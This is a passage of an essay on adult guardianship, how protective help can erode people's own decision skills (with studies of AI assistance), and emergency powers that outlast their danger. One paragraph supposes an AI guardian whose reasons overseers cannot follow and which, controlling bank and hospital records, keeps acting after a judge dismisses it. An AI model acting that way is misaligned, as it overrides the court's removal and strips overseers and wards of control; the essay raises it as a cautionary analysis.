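English chaired the committee that drafted the Act and Kohn was its reporter, so they designed a remedy for the problem they are explaining. Maine offers an early test because it was the first state to adopt the Act, in 2018. The law took effect there in late 2019, and full orders still made up more than 90% of guardianships from 2019 to 2021. That period includes some months under the old law, and habits in small county courts may take longer than two years to change. Maine also changed the Act's wording. The *Maine Revised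 Statutes* require a judge to choose a lesser order only if it would also "provide adequate protection" for the person, and a cautious judge could use that phrase to justify a full order. Still, the result suggests that changing the forms is not enough by itself.

Lawyers may make more difference. Disability Scoop's *Adults In Guardianships Often Never Receive Legal Counsel* (2024) reports that the adult had no lawyer in 75% of the 2,334 cases in the Maine study. Among people with developmental disabilities, 90% had none. Maine appoints lawyers in roughly the way Alternative A does, so the drafters were badly wrong there in expecting that nearly everyone would get one. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview* (2026) gives the outcomes for 2021. Among adults without a lawyer, 76% ended up under full guardianship and 21%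 had no guardian. Among those with a lawyer, 56% had a full guardian and 33% had none.

William Avantaggio, a Maine probate judge, told The Maine Monitor that this was probably correlation, not causation. He argued that people who can ask for a lawyer tend to need a guardian less. That must explain some of the difference, though the study cannot show how much. But it is also a reason not to make people ask for a lawyer, because those who least understand the case are the least likely to ask for one.

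Supported decision-making is harder to assess. Maine's judges must consider it before appointing a guardian but seldom use it, and no court or state body has tracked how often they do, according to The Maine Monitor's *Six takeaways from the Monitor’s guardianship investigation*. Some families don't want it. In the Monitor's *The decision that can last a lifetime*, relatives of disabled adults say full guardianship is essential to protect those adults from scams and abuse, and lets the family arrange medical care and housing. A supporter can explain a scam to someone but cannot cancel the payment, which a protective arrangement might allow if a judge approved it in time.

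### Restoration, missing records and abuse

Very few people seem to get their rights back. According to the Center for American Progress, Virginia courts restored the rights of ten people between 2015 and 2021, while granting more than 4,000 guardianships. Dementia rarely improves, so a low rate is expected. But dementia is unlikely to be the only reason if Virginia's cases are at all similar to those in the Iowa survey, where only 10% of appointments were for Alzheimer's disease or dementia and 62% were for intellectual disabilities. Kohn and English point out that most people with intellectual disabilities can make at least some decisions with support.

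No one knows how typical Virginia is. A US Senate committee found in 2018 that few states could count the people under guardianship or report what powers their guardians had. Legal Services Corporation's *Understanding Adult Guardianship Through Civil Court Data* (2025) still described public information on these cases as often limited. The figures that are published can also be unclear. For Alabama in 2023–24, the Center for American Progress reports that 22% of guardianships were full and 7% limited, which leaves 71% unexplained.

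When The Maine Monitor surveyed the state's probate courts, ten replied. Some did little to check whether a proposed guardian was fit for the role. Some also did not know whether the adults under guardianship were alive or dead, so the annual report and review cannot have been working in those courts as the Act intends.

Outsiders have found most of the known abuse by going through case files. According to the National Center for State Courts, the Associated Press examined 2,200 randomly chosen cases in 1987 and called the system "dangerously burdened and troubled". Its series led to the first national reform conference the following year. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office studied 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. In 12 of them, the courts had failed to oversee the guardian after the appointment. Disability Rights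 Nebraska (2024) spent a year reading county court files and found that guardians regularly paid themselves thousands of dollars without itemising the work. A scandal over one Nebraska guardian, Judith Widener, had already drawn public attention to the problem.

Prosecutors sometimes act. In January 2019 a Nevada judge sentenced April Parks, a court-appointed professional guardian who had exploited many of the people in her care, to between 16 and 40 years in prison. These cases don't show how common abuse is, since investigators chose the 20 cases because something had gone wrong, and many guardians are unpaid relatives. They do show that a guardian can meet every requirement for appointment and then steal for years if nobody reads the accounts.

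### Reform in 2025 and 2026

Recent American reforms have strengthened some protections for adults facing guardianship and loosened others. Kansas enacted its version of the Uniform Act, effective January 1, 2026, according to the Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction Act* (2025). It chose Alternative B, so every unrepresented adult gets a lawyer regardless of income, and the right extends to proceedings to remove a guardian, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *HB2359* (2025). But the Kansas drafting committee made the visitor optional because it doubted that the state could afford one in every case. It also wanted hearings to go ahead whenever the person chose not to attend, while the Uniform Act requires repeated refusals.

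Washington, which has used the Uniform Act since 2022, narrowed its right to counsel in 2026 to adults who object to the petition, though someone who doesn't understand what a guardian is may never object. In 2025 Utah created exceptions to its right to counsel for adults with intellectual disabilities. Alaska's legislature was considering the Uniform Act in April 2026. The coalition opposed part of the bill because it followed Alternative A, while Alaska already required a lawyer for everyone who couldn't afford one. A model statute can therefore weaken the law in a state that already gives more protection, even if it improves the law elsewhere.

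By contrast, Maine's highest court held in 2026 that lawyers in guardianship cases must be effective, and it set out how people under guardianship can challenge one who isn't, according to a news report republished by NASGA (2026), a group that campaigns against guardianship abuse. A disabled man had asked a probate court to end his guardianship, lost, and argued on appeal that his lawyer had been ineffective. The ruling helps only people who already have a lawyer.

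Ireland has been replacing its wardship system. Under Victorian legislation, an adult who became a ward of court lost control of almost every important decision, and many remained wards for life. The Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which came into force in April 2023, closed wardship to new adult cases and gave the courts until April 2026 to review and discharge every existing ward. Some people leaving wardship may need no formal arrangement. Others can appoint an assistant to help them decide or a co-decision-maker to decide jointly with them. For those who cannot decide even with that help, a court can still appoint a decision-making representative to decide for them.

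### Whether anyone should decide for another adult

The UN committee that monitors the disability convention thinks even this last power should be abolished. Its General Comment No. 1, adopted in 2014, says that countries must replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for a person, with support for the person's own decisions. The committee does not consider it enough to offer support alongside guardianship.

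The committee distinguishes mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, their standing to make them. It rejects tests like England's because everyone has an equal right to legal capacity, however much their skill varies. It objects that people apply such tests mainly to those with disabilities, that nobody can reliably assess the inner workings of another mind, and that people who fail them lose a basic right. This partly resembles Carter's opacity respect, though Carter requires a minimum level of ability and the committee doesn't.

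Critics answer with cases of severe incapacity. The retired man might be unconscious in the first week after his stroke, when no amount of support could help him decide whether surgeons should operate. Someone else would have to decide. The committee says that person should then act on the "best interpretation" of his will and preferences, not on what they think is best for him. The critics say this is still substitute decision-making, under a name that makes it harder to supervise. The Uniform Act already requires a guardian to start from what the person would have decided, so the two approaches might well lead to the same decision in his case.

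The committee's approach and the Uniform Act can lead to different results when a person can express a wish but cannot understand what it involves. Suppose a month later the man insists on going home alone, but ten minutes after each conversation he has forgotten that he can't get out of bed. Supporters can explain it again and arrange as much help at home as possible. If he still insists, the committee's approach gives great weight to what he says he wants, while a court applying the Uniform Act could authorise his daughter to keep him in care. Critics would add that his will and his preferences may conflict, since for years he had told everyone he wanted to live to see his grandchildren grow up. Somebody would then have to choose between the two, they argue.

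The wording of Article 12(4) partly supports each side. It never mentions guardianship and requires respect for the person's will and preferences. But it also requires measures to be proportional and as brief as possible, and critics argue that such limits make most sense for measures that restrict people. Canada, Australia and Ireland all declared when they ratified the convention that they understood it to permit substitute decision-making with safeguards.

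The critics seem right about the unconscious man, and probably about the one who keeps forgetting that he can't stand. But these cases justify much less than courts order. Someone who cannot choose a treatment this month may be able to choose where to live next year, and a full, permanent guardianship takes away both choices. Where more than nine in ten orders are full, the committee's complaint about how guardianship is practiced is much stronger than its case for abolishing guardianship entirely.

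### The court above the guardian

Every safeguard in the Uniform Act depends on a court with authority over the guardian. When the daughter accepts her appointment, section 109 puts her under the court's jurisdiction. The court then gives her letters of office, which certify her authority to the hospital and the care home. If the judge removes her, the hospital and care home can follow her successor's instructions instead. She cannot keep her power by insisting that her father still needs her, because it depends on other people respecting the court's order.

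The court also has to understand what the guardian is doing. Suppose she reports that she moved her father to a cheaper home because he preferred the garden. A court visitor can ask him about it, look at the garden and compare the bills. The judge needs to be able to tell whether her explanation is honest, but doesn't need to be better than she is at caring for someone after a stroke. This is feasible because the guardian, the visitor and the judge have roughly similar abilities, and because she makes few enough important decisions for someone to check them. Even so, some courts in Maine lost track of whether people under guardianship were alive. If no visitor could follow an AI guardian's reasons, the court would have to take its word at the annual review. If the AI also controlled the bank and the hospital's records, it could keep acting as guardian after a judge had dismissed it.

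## How protection can make people less able to decide

When a court reviews a guardianship each year, it asks whether the person still needs a guardian, but the guardianship itself may have increased that need. A guardian who pays the bills, books the appointments and chooses the meals leaves the ward little chance to practise these tasks. As the ward gets worse at them, the guardian takes over more, and the ward practises even less. An AI assistant could take this loop further than a human guardian would, because it can do far more of the ward's tasks.

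### A model of the loop

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a man's skill at managing money starts at 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a guardian takes over whenever it is below 0.6. Each month that the guardian manages the money, the man's skill falls by 10%. Each month that he manages it himself, even with mistakes, he closes 10% of the gap between his skill and 1.

| | Guardian takes over | Guardian leaves him alone |
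|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| Round 1 | 0.522 | 0.622 |
| Round 2 | 0.470 | 0.660 |
| Round 3 | 0.423 | 0.694 |

After three rounds, the guardian's intervention has produced a score of 0.423, which the guardian can cite as proof that it was right to step in. If the guardian had left him alone, he would have passed the threshold in the first round.

The loop can also make a false finding true. Suppose another man has a skill of 0.62, but the guardian mistakenly measures it as 0.58 and takes over. One round later his skill has fallen to 0.558, so even an accurate test would put him below the threshold.

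The man would need four rounds of practice to regain the skill he loses in three rounds of takeover, but a guardian that applies the threshold every round never allows him the first. Sharing the work equally doesn't help either, because skill in this model settles near the share of rounds in which he does the task himself. If he does it half the time, his skill stays at about 0.5 and he keeps failing to meet the threshold. The threshold is fixed, unlike in Wikler's example of the farm and the city.

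The model assumes that people improve when left alone, but someone with advancing dementia would lose skill even then, and a man who loses all his savings in the first round has no money left to practise with. The model also treats the loss of skill as automatic, whereas *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models effort as a choice that depends partly on how useful people think the AI is. People could then lose skill even if no one takes a task away from them, because good help gives them less reason to try.

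The loop can occur in real life only if help reduces skill and the helper responds to the loss by helping more. Most of the research tests only whether help reduces skill.

### Help and choice in nursing homes

Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer tested this in 1982 with 72 nursing-home residents and a simple jigsaw puzzle. They randomly assigned the residents to practice sessions with hands-on help, sessions with only verbal encouragement, or no sessions. When the residents later tried the puzzle alone, those who had received encouragement had improved and those who had received help had got worse. Because the assignment was random, the help probably caused the difference. But the experiment was small, and doing a jigsaw is very different from deciding where to live. It also didn't show whether the helped residents lost practice or confidence, though either could drive the loop.

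Langer's earlier study with Judith Rodin, published in 1976, is more famous but weaker. The manager of a Connecticut nursing home told the residents of one floor that they were responsible for their own lives, and let them choose a plant to look after and which night to watch a film. He told the residents of another floor that the staff were responsible for them. They were given a plant that the nurses watered, and the staff picked their film night. Three weeks later, by the researchers' overall measure, 93% of the first group had improved and 71% of the second had declined. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second.

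The researchers chose at random which floor got which talk, but they did not randomly assign individual residents, so other differences between the floors could explain the results. They also published a correction in 1978 because they had miscalculated the statistics on deaths. The corrected difference was not significant by the usual standard. The same year, Richard Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up another experiment, in which residents had benefited from choosing or knowing in advance when student visitors would come. Those residents declined after the visits ended. Giving people control and then withdrawing it may leave them no better off, and possibly worse.

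The psychologist Margret Baltes and her team watched residents and staff in nursing homes and recorded what each did immediately after the other acted. Staff usually helped promptly when residents waited for help with dressing or eating, but mostly ignored residents who managed by themselves. A lonely resident was therefore more likely to get company by waiting for help. These observations alone can't show that the attention caused the dependence, because the staff may have been helping the people who needed it. But in a later study, Baltes and her colleagues trained staff to encourage independence, and the residents then did more for themselves.

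Baltes came to think that dependence could sometimes be sensible. An old woman who lets a nurse dress her may have more energy for visitors in the afternoon. Whether she has lost anything important depends partly on whether she chose the arrangement.

### The missing evidence on guardianship

No controlled study seems to have measured whether guardianship itself makes people less capable. In the National Core Indicators, an American survey of people who use disability services, people with guardians report less say in everyday choices than people without them. But courts tend to appoint guardians for people who already find decisions hardest, so the two groups would differ even if guardianship did no harm.

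Researchers could better estimate whether guardianship makes people less able to decide by studying courts that assign cases to judges at random, where some judges grant guardianship more readily than others. Chance would then leave some people with guardians and similar people without them. Researchers would still have to find both groups years later and test their abilities.

The lack of evidence matters when someone asks a court to restore their rights. A woman who has not handled money for ten years may do badly when the evaluator asks her about a budget, and nobody can tell how much of that is due to her disability and how much to lack of practice.

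### Doctors who got used to AI

AI help is easier to study than AI guardianship because researchers can switch the help off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without the software.

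If the software caused that drop, it made experienced doctors worse within months. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The clinics did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, mostly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Those patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, although more of the patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which could make a large difference.

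Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they started using it. They may have lost more skill than the software made up for, or something about the patients or the workload may have lowered the rate across all examinations.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors found them in 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after, but the improvement from before to after was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination.

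This trial was planned in advance and was much larger, but it also lacked a comparison group that never used the software. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the final phase. The results are also compatible with a modest loss of skill, though they suggest that a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely to be typical.

### Students and programmers

Trials that assign help at random give stronger evidence because the groups start out alike. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) ranks studies by how well they can show cause, and puts trials that randomly assign the kind of help first. In one of these, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students different tools for practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later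 exam taken without AI. Other students used a version of the same model instructed to give hints instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice and did not do detectably worse in the exam than students without AI, so the way the AI helped seems to have mattered more than how much it helped.

Even a few minutes of help from AI can affect how well people work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave a randomly chosen group a chatbot for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, the chatbot group solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and people who were bad at fractions could avoid exclusion by copying the chatbot's answers.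 A second experiment tested people beforehand to fix this, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Participants could skip problems without losing pay, so some of the gap may reflect irritation at losing the chatbot.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This fits the results from the mathematics students, but the participants chose how to use the chatbot, and people who ask for answers may also give up more easily.

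Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly gave an AI assistant to some of 52 programmers who were learning an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and was not significantly faster. The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to check an AI system's work. If the same thing happened to people with an AI guardian, they would become less able to notice its mistakes as they came to depend on it more.

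These trials mostly measure effects after minutes, days or weeks, and longer-term evidence is harder to interpret. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, whose homework marks rose and closed-book exam marks fell after they adopted AI. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is what we would expect from the short trials.

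### Handing over personal decisions

People come closer to being wards of an AI system when they let it decide what to say to their partner or whether to leave a job. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's picture of reality, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation rarely shows what someone truly values or does next.

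Severe risks were rare. The most common, that the AI could distort a person's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Some people asked what to say at every step of a romance and sent the AI's messages word for word. In about 50 cases, people sent messages that the AI had written or coached them to write, and many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

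In these conversations, people asked the AI to decide, and it did. That differs from self-appointed guardianship, but the habit could lead to it, since someone who asks an assistant about everything has little reason to object when it starts deciding without being asked.

In a separate sample of chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its models only to please users could therefore encourage dependence without intending to. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

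The study can't show that AI made anyone less able to decide. It examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow a person over months. People who are already struggling may also be the ones who ask an AI to run their lives. The rated conversations became more worrying between late 2024 and late 2025, but a change in who left ratings could explain that.

### When help builds skill

Some randomised trials have found that using AI improved people's skills rather than weakening them. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another trial, with 968 participants, people who practised responding with empathy and got AI feedback on their attempts improved by almost one standard deviation. *Experimental Evidence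 on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews many such trials, including one in which students who had used ChatGPT did better on a practical test in virtual reality without it.

Workers may also learn from an assistant. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company's customer-support staff who used an AI tool that suggested replies. When the tool broke down, the staff still worked faster than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from some of its suggestions.

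People seem to gain when they do the thinking and the AI explains or corrects, and to lose when it hands them the result, so help does not inevitably cause the loop. Fan considers this pattern consistent but not yet established, because no trial has randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did.

Some skills are also not worth keeping. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as a loss of power when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why, because it defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A driver who has forgotten how to read a map still chooses where to go and gets there. If the GPS chose the destination, she would have lost control even if she read maps very well. Forgetting how to read a map does make her more vulnerable if the GPS breaks,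 and her position is worse if a guardian controls the only working GPS.

### Telling support from custody

The retired man might be glad never to pay a gas bill again but still want to be able to judge whether a friend is likely to repay a loan. An assistant that supported him would ask which skills he wanted to keep. It could let him estimate the risk himself before giving its own estimate and reasons, and then let him decide. An assistant that acted as his guardian would only tell him whether it had approved the payment. He might get equally good results for years with either, but only the first would leave him able to manage without the assistant or to argue with it.

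An assistant can go too far in trying to keep people able to decide for themselves. If someone asks for the odds and the assistant makes them do the calculation for practice, it is being paternalistic in a new way. This might not even work. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which specific suggestions led to far more revisions than questions designed to make students reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions.

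Letting people choose how the assistant helps them avoids much of this harm. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer an optional mode that serves long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who just does the task, a collaborator who thinks it through with them, or a coach who challenges them. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues compare a good assistant to a parent who refuses a child's requests for candy, but their proposal is very different from parenthood because a child can't overrule a parent in this way.

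Some researchers have tried to build the distinction into a system's objectives. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, have a small language model write several replies to a distressed user. Four other models score each reply, and the system sends the one with the highest value of

U = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

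Here "autonomy" measures how much a reply supports the user's own choices, and "dependency" measures how likely the reply is to make them rely on the system. Coercion has the largest weight, so a caring reply that pressures someone can score lower than a plainer one that doesn't.

Average U rose from 0.16 to 0.41, but about four fifths of the improvement came from a drop in coercion, from 2.053 to 1.891. Dependency barely changed, falling from 2.327 to 2.301. The models that chose the replies also graded the results, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The test conversations were artificial, and the only human judge preferred the new system's replies in 14 of 24 cases. A more fundamental problem is that the dependency score is a prediction based on the wording of a reply. Nobody measured whether users coped better on their own a month later, which would be needed to show that the system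 was supporting them.

### Why a guardian in charge cannot detect the loop

Suppose the assistant has taken over the man's account and wants to check whether he still needs its help. The state of his finances would mostly reflect the assistant's own work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's results on logic puzzles while using AI overestimated how well they did afterwards without it. A guardian that relied on assisted results could therefore miss a decline in the man's own ability.

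The guardian could instead withdraw its help for an afternoon and test him. In the model, this would correctly show that his skill had fallen from 0.58 to 0.423, but not why. A progressive illness could produce the same series of scores, and a guardian that already believed he was failing would take them as confirmation. The table's last column contains the figures that would correct this belief, but the guardian can never collect them while it remains in charge. More frequent or more accurate tests would only record the same decline in greater detail.

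To find out, the guardian would have to hand back some decisions for long enough to let him improve, and track his skill as well as whether he passed. After three rounds of takeover, one round on his own would raise his score from 0.423 to 0.481. He would still fail, but his score would have risen for the first time. A system with thousands of users near the threshold could learn more by leaving a random half of them in charge of their own money and comparing the two groups a year later.

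Such a trial would need the users' consent and a limit on their losses, and some users would probably still lose money that the guardian could have saved. Someone other than the guardian would also have to order the trial, because a guardian that relies on its own finding that the users are incompetent will treat the trial as harmful to people it should protect.

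## Emergency exceptions to consent and why they persist

An emergency may leave no time to ask for consent, whereas a guardian that won't let people practise managing their own money has usually had plenty. Even people who strongly oppose paternalism accept that a stranger may act without consent in such an emergency. Mill allowed a passer-by to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. Doctors use a similar power every day and usually lose it within hours, but governments have sometimes kept their emergency powers for decades.

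### When doctors may treat without consent

Suppose the retired man's stroke is a bleed in the brain that will kill him within two hours unless a surgeon operates. He is unconscious. The surgeon may go ahead without consent if four conditions hold:

- he faces serious harm very soon;
- he cannot make the decision himself;
- there is no time to reach anyone who could make it for him; and
- the surgeon knows of no refusal that covers the operation.

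The first condition excludes treatment that can wait, however sensible it is. According to LSU Law Center's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?*, judges usually describe the exception as covering treatment that saves a life or prevents permanent disability, though in practice it also covers examinations to find out whether someone needs treatment. MDedge, a news site for doctors, gives a looser test of whether waiting for consent would significantly harm the patient. Under either test, the surgeon could not remove a harmless mole while the man was unconscious.

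The second and third conditions return the decision to other people as soon as they can make it. If the man wakes and understands what is happening, he decides. If he doesn't wake but his daughter is in the waiting room with authority to decide, the surgeon must ask her. MSD Manuals' *Consent and Surrogate Decision Making* explains that a surrogate must follow the patient's expressed wishes as far as she knows them.

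The fourth condition stops doctors from using an emergency to get round a refusal. Under Loma Linda University's policy, the exception does not apply if the patient has validly refused the treatment, or if a religious belief or a relative's report suggests the patient would refuse it. The policy still lets doctors treat an unrelated emergency, so a man who has refused chemotherapy can have surgery after a car crash. A doctor who disagrees with a refusal has to challenge it in court when the patient makes it. According to LSU Law Center's *Refusal of Care*, waiting until the patient is unconscious and then treating him is battery.

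The capacity condition is the easiest to abuse. VACEP, an association of emergency doctors in Virginia, advises that a doctor can treat a patient who objects if the patient lacks capacity and the other conditions hold. Some such rule is necessary, because a man with a head injury may fight off the people trying to help him. But a doctor could also dismiss a sound objection as confusion. VACEP therefore tells doctors to record why the treatment could not wait, why they judged the patient incapable and why they could not find someone else to decide. Virginia's supreme court has recognised the exception without defining its limits, so a later reviewer may have to rely mostly on those notes.

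### Research on unconscious patients

Testing a new treatment on an unconscious stranger is harder to justify than giving an established one, because the researcher wants knowledge as well as the patient's recovery. American regulators have allowed it since 1996 under what FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls a "narrow exception". eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* lists the full conditions. An ethics committee must approve the whole study in advance, with the agreement of a doctor who takes no other part in it. The patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the new one must offer the patients themselves a prospect of benefit. Researchers must also have no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand and ask them while they are well.

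The rule requires researchers to state in their plan, based on scientific evidence, how long after the injury the treatment could still work, rather than decide at the bedside that there is no time to ask. If the treatment could work for up to three hours, they must try within that time to reach someone who can consent for the patient or, failing that, a relative who can object. They then report those attempts to the committee.

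Researchers must also consult the communities that the patients will come from, announce the study before it starts and publish the results. They must tell the patient, or his family if he is still incapacitated, about the study as soon as feasible, and either may end his participation at any time without penalty. If a committee turns a study down, the sponsor must tell the regulator and any other committee considering much the same study, which makes it harder to keep asking until a lenient committee agrees.

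### Emergency guardians

Suppose the man survives the operation but still cannot follow a conversation, and somebody has to choose a rehabilitation unit for him this week. The ordinary guardianship procedure would take too long. Section 312 of the Uniform Act lets a judge appoint an emergency guardian if doing so is likely to prevent substantial harm, nobody else is authorized and willing to act, and there is reason to believe he meets the ordinary test for guardianship.

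The appointment lasts at most 60 days, and the judge may extend it once by up to 60 more if the same conditions still hold. The guardian has only the powers listed in the order. If the judge appoints the guardian before the man is notified, the court must hold a hearing within five days. The appointment doesn't count as a finding that he needs a permanent guardian, so his daughter would still have to prove her case from the beginning. Colorado's statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Emergency guardian*, sets the same initial limit, and courts there must appoint a lawyer for him immediately.

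Washington has since narrowed this exception, while Maine has widened it. Washington's original version, in Justia's *Emergency guardian for adult* (2019), required a risk of "substantial harm". The later text from the Washington State Legislature (2023) requires "substantial and irreparable harm", and the judge must find that nothing less restrictive would meet the need. Maine redefined substantial harm in 2021. Under the Maine Legislature's *Emergency guardian*, it now includes a delay in discharging someone from hospital until a guardian is in place. A long stay can harm a patient, but he also occupies a bed that the hospital wants back, and nobody has to show that this particular patient is suffering.

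### Emergency powers with an end built in

In some crises, the Roman Republic gave one man, the dictator, command over the whole state. He could not appoint himself. A consul, one of the two chief magistrates, named him, usually at the Senate's request, and he served for at most six months. In the historian Livy's account, which may be partly legend, Cincinnatus left his farm to become dictator in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks. The system worked for centuries, but the time limit depended on the dictator's willingness to obey it. Sulla took the office without a limit in 82 BC and Julius Caesar took it for life in 44 BC, and nobody in Rome could defeat their armies.

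In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to extend over time. The executive could declare an emergency alone, but only for a week or so, until the legislature could vote. A simple majority could then extend it for about two months. The next two-month extension would require 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman calls this the "supermajoritarian escalator".

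In a legislature of 100 members, a government with 65 loyal votes could sustain an emergency through the first two stages by itself. It would then need five votes from its opponents, and later fifteen. The opponents would probably supply them during an invasion, but not for a danger that only the government still saw. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

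### How long emergencies last

In 1976, the United States tried to stop national emergencies from continuing indefinitely. A Senate committee had found four old ones still in force, including one Franklin Roosevelt declared during the bank crisis of 1933, according to Little (2025) in *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?*. Congress ended all four and passed the National Emergencies Act, under which a declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it. The Act's supporters did not foresee that presidents would keep renewing declarations.

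Presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act by June 2026. The status notes in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* show that at least 47 of these are still in force, 24 of them more than ten years old. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that 30 were in force in February 2019. Most of the emergencies support economic sanctions, and the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* finds that emergencies of this kind often last nearly a decade. The emergency declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001 has lasted much longer, and *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reports its latest renewal.

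The oldest US national emergency still in effect dates from November 14, 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American embassy staff hostage. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. In November 2026 the president renewed the emergency for another year because, according to The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two countries are still carrying out the 1981 agreements. The emergency has therefore lasted 47 years, partly because of the settlement that ended the hostage crisis.

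France kept modified versions of its main emergency powers after its state of emergency ended, so a count of emergencies would miss them. The government declared the emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. A new law put the modified powers into ordinary legislation just before the emergency expired on November 1, 2017. Officials could still confine a suspect to a particular town, close a place of worship and, with a judge's permission, search a home. Parliament set several of these powers to expire at the end of 2020, then postponed the date, and made them permanent in 2021.

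In "Autocratization by Decree" (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. A hypothetical 4% risk in an ordinary year would correspond to a 7% risk in an emergency. The study can't fully separate the effect of emergency powers from other causes, since a war or economic collapse can itself damage a democracy, and leaders who already want more power may be quicker to declare an emergency.

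### Why the powers outlast the danger

In the United States, the president both uses emergency powers and decides when to give them up. Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote of both houses, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes were unconstitutional without the president's signature. Congress now needs two thirds of each house to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency at the Mexican border, but President Trump vetoed the resolution. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should continue, which it has almost never done, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

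Supporters of an emergency measure can treat almost any result as a reason to keep it. If no attack follows, the measure seems to have worked, and if one does, the country seems to need more of it. On July 14, 2016, President François Hollande said that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency by six months. The attack happened while the emergency powers were in force, which could equally have been taken as evidence against them.

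Renewing a state of emergency is also safer for a politician than ending it. If a serious attack has a 1% chance of happening next year whether or not the emergency continues, a president who ends the emergency takes a 1% risk of lasting blame. A president who renews it takes almost no risk, because the harm is spread across many people, most of whom never trace it to the renewal. Doctors face a similar imbalance. LSU Law Center tells them that it is generally better to explain to a jury why they helped someone than to stand by while a child loses a limb. The imbalance does less damage in medicine because the patient usually wakes up and can decide for themselves again.

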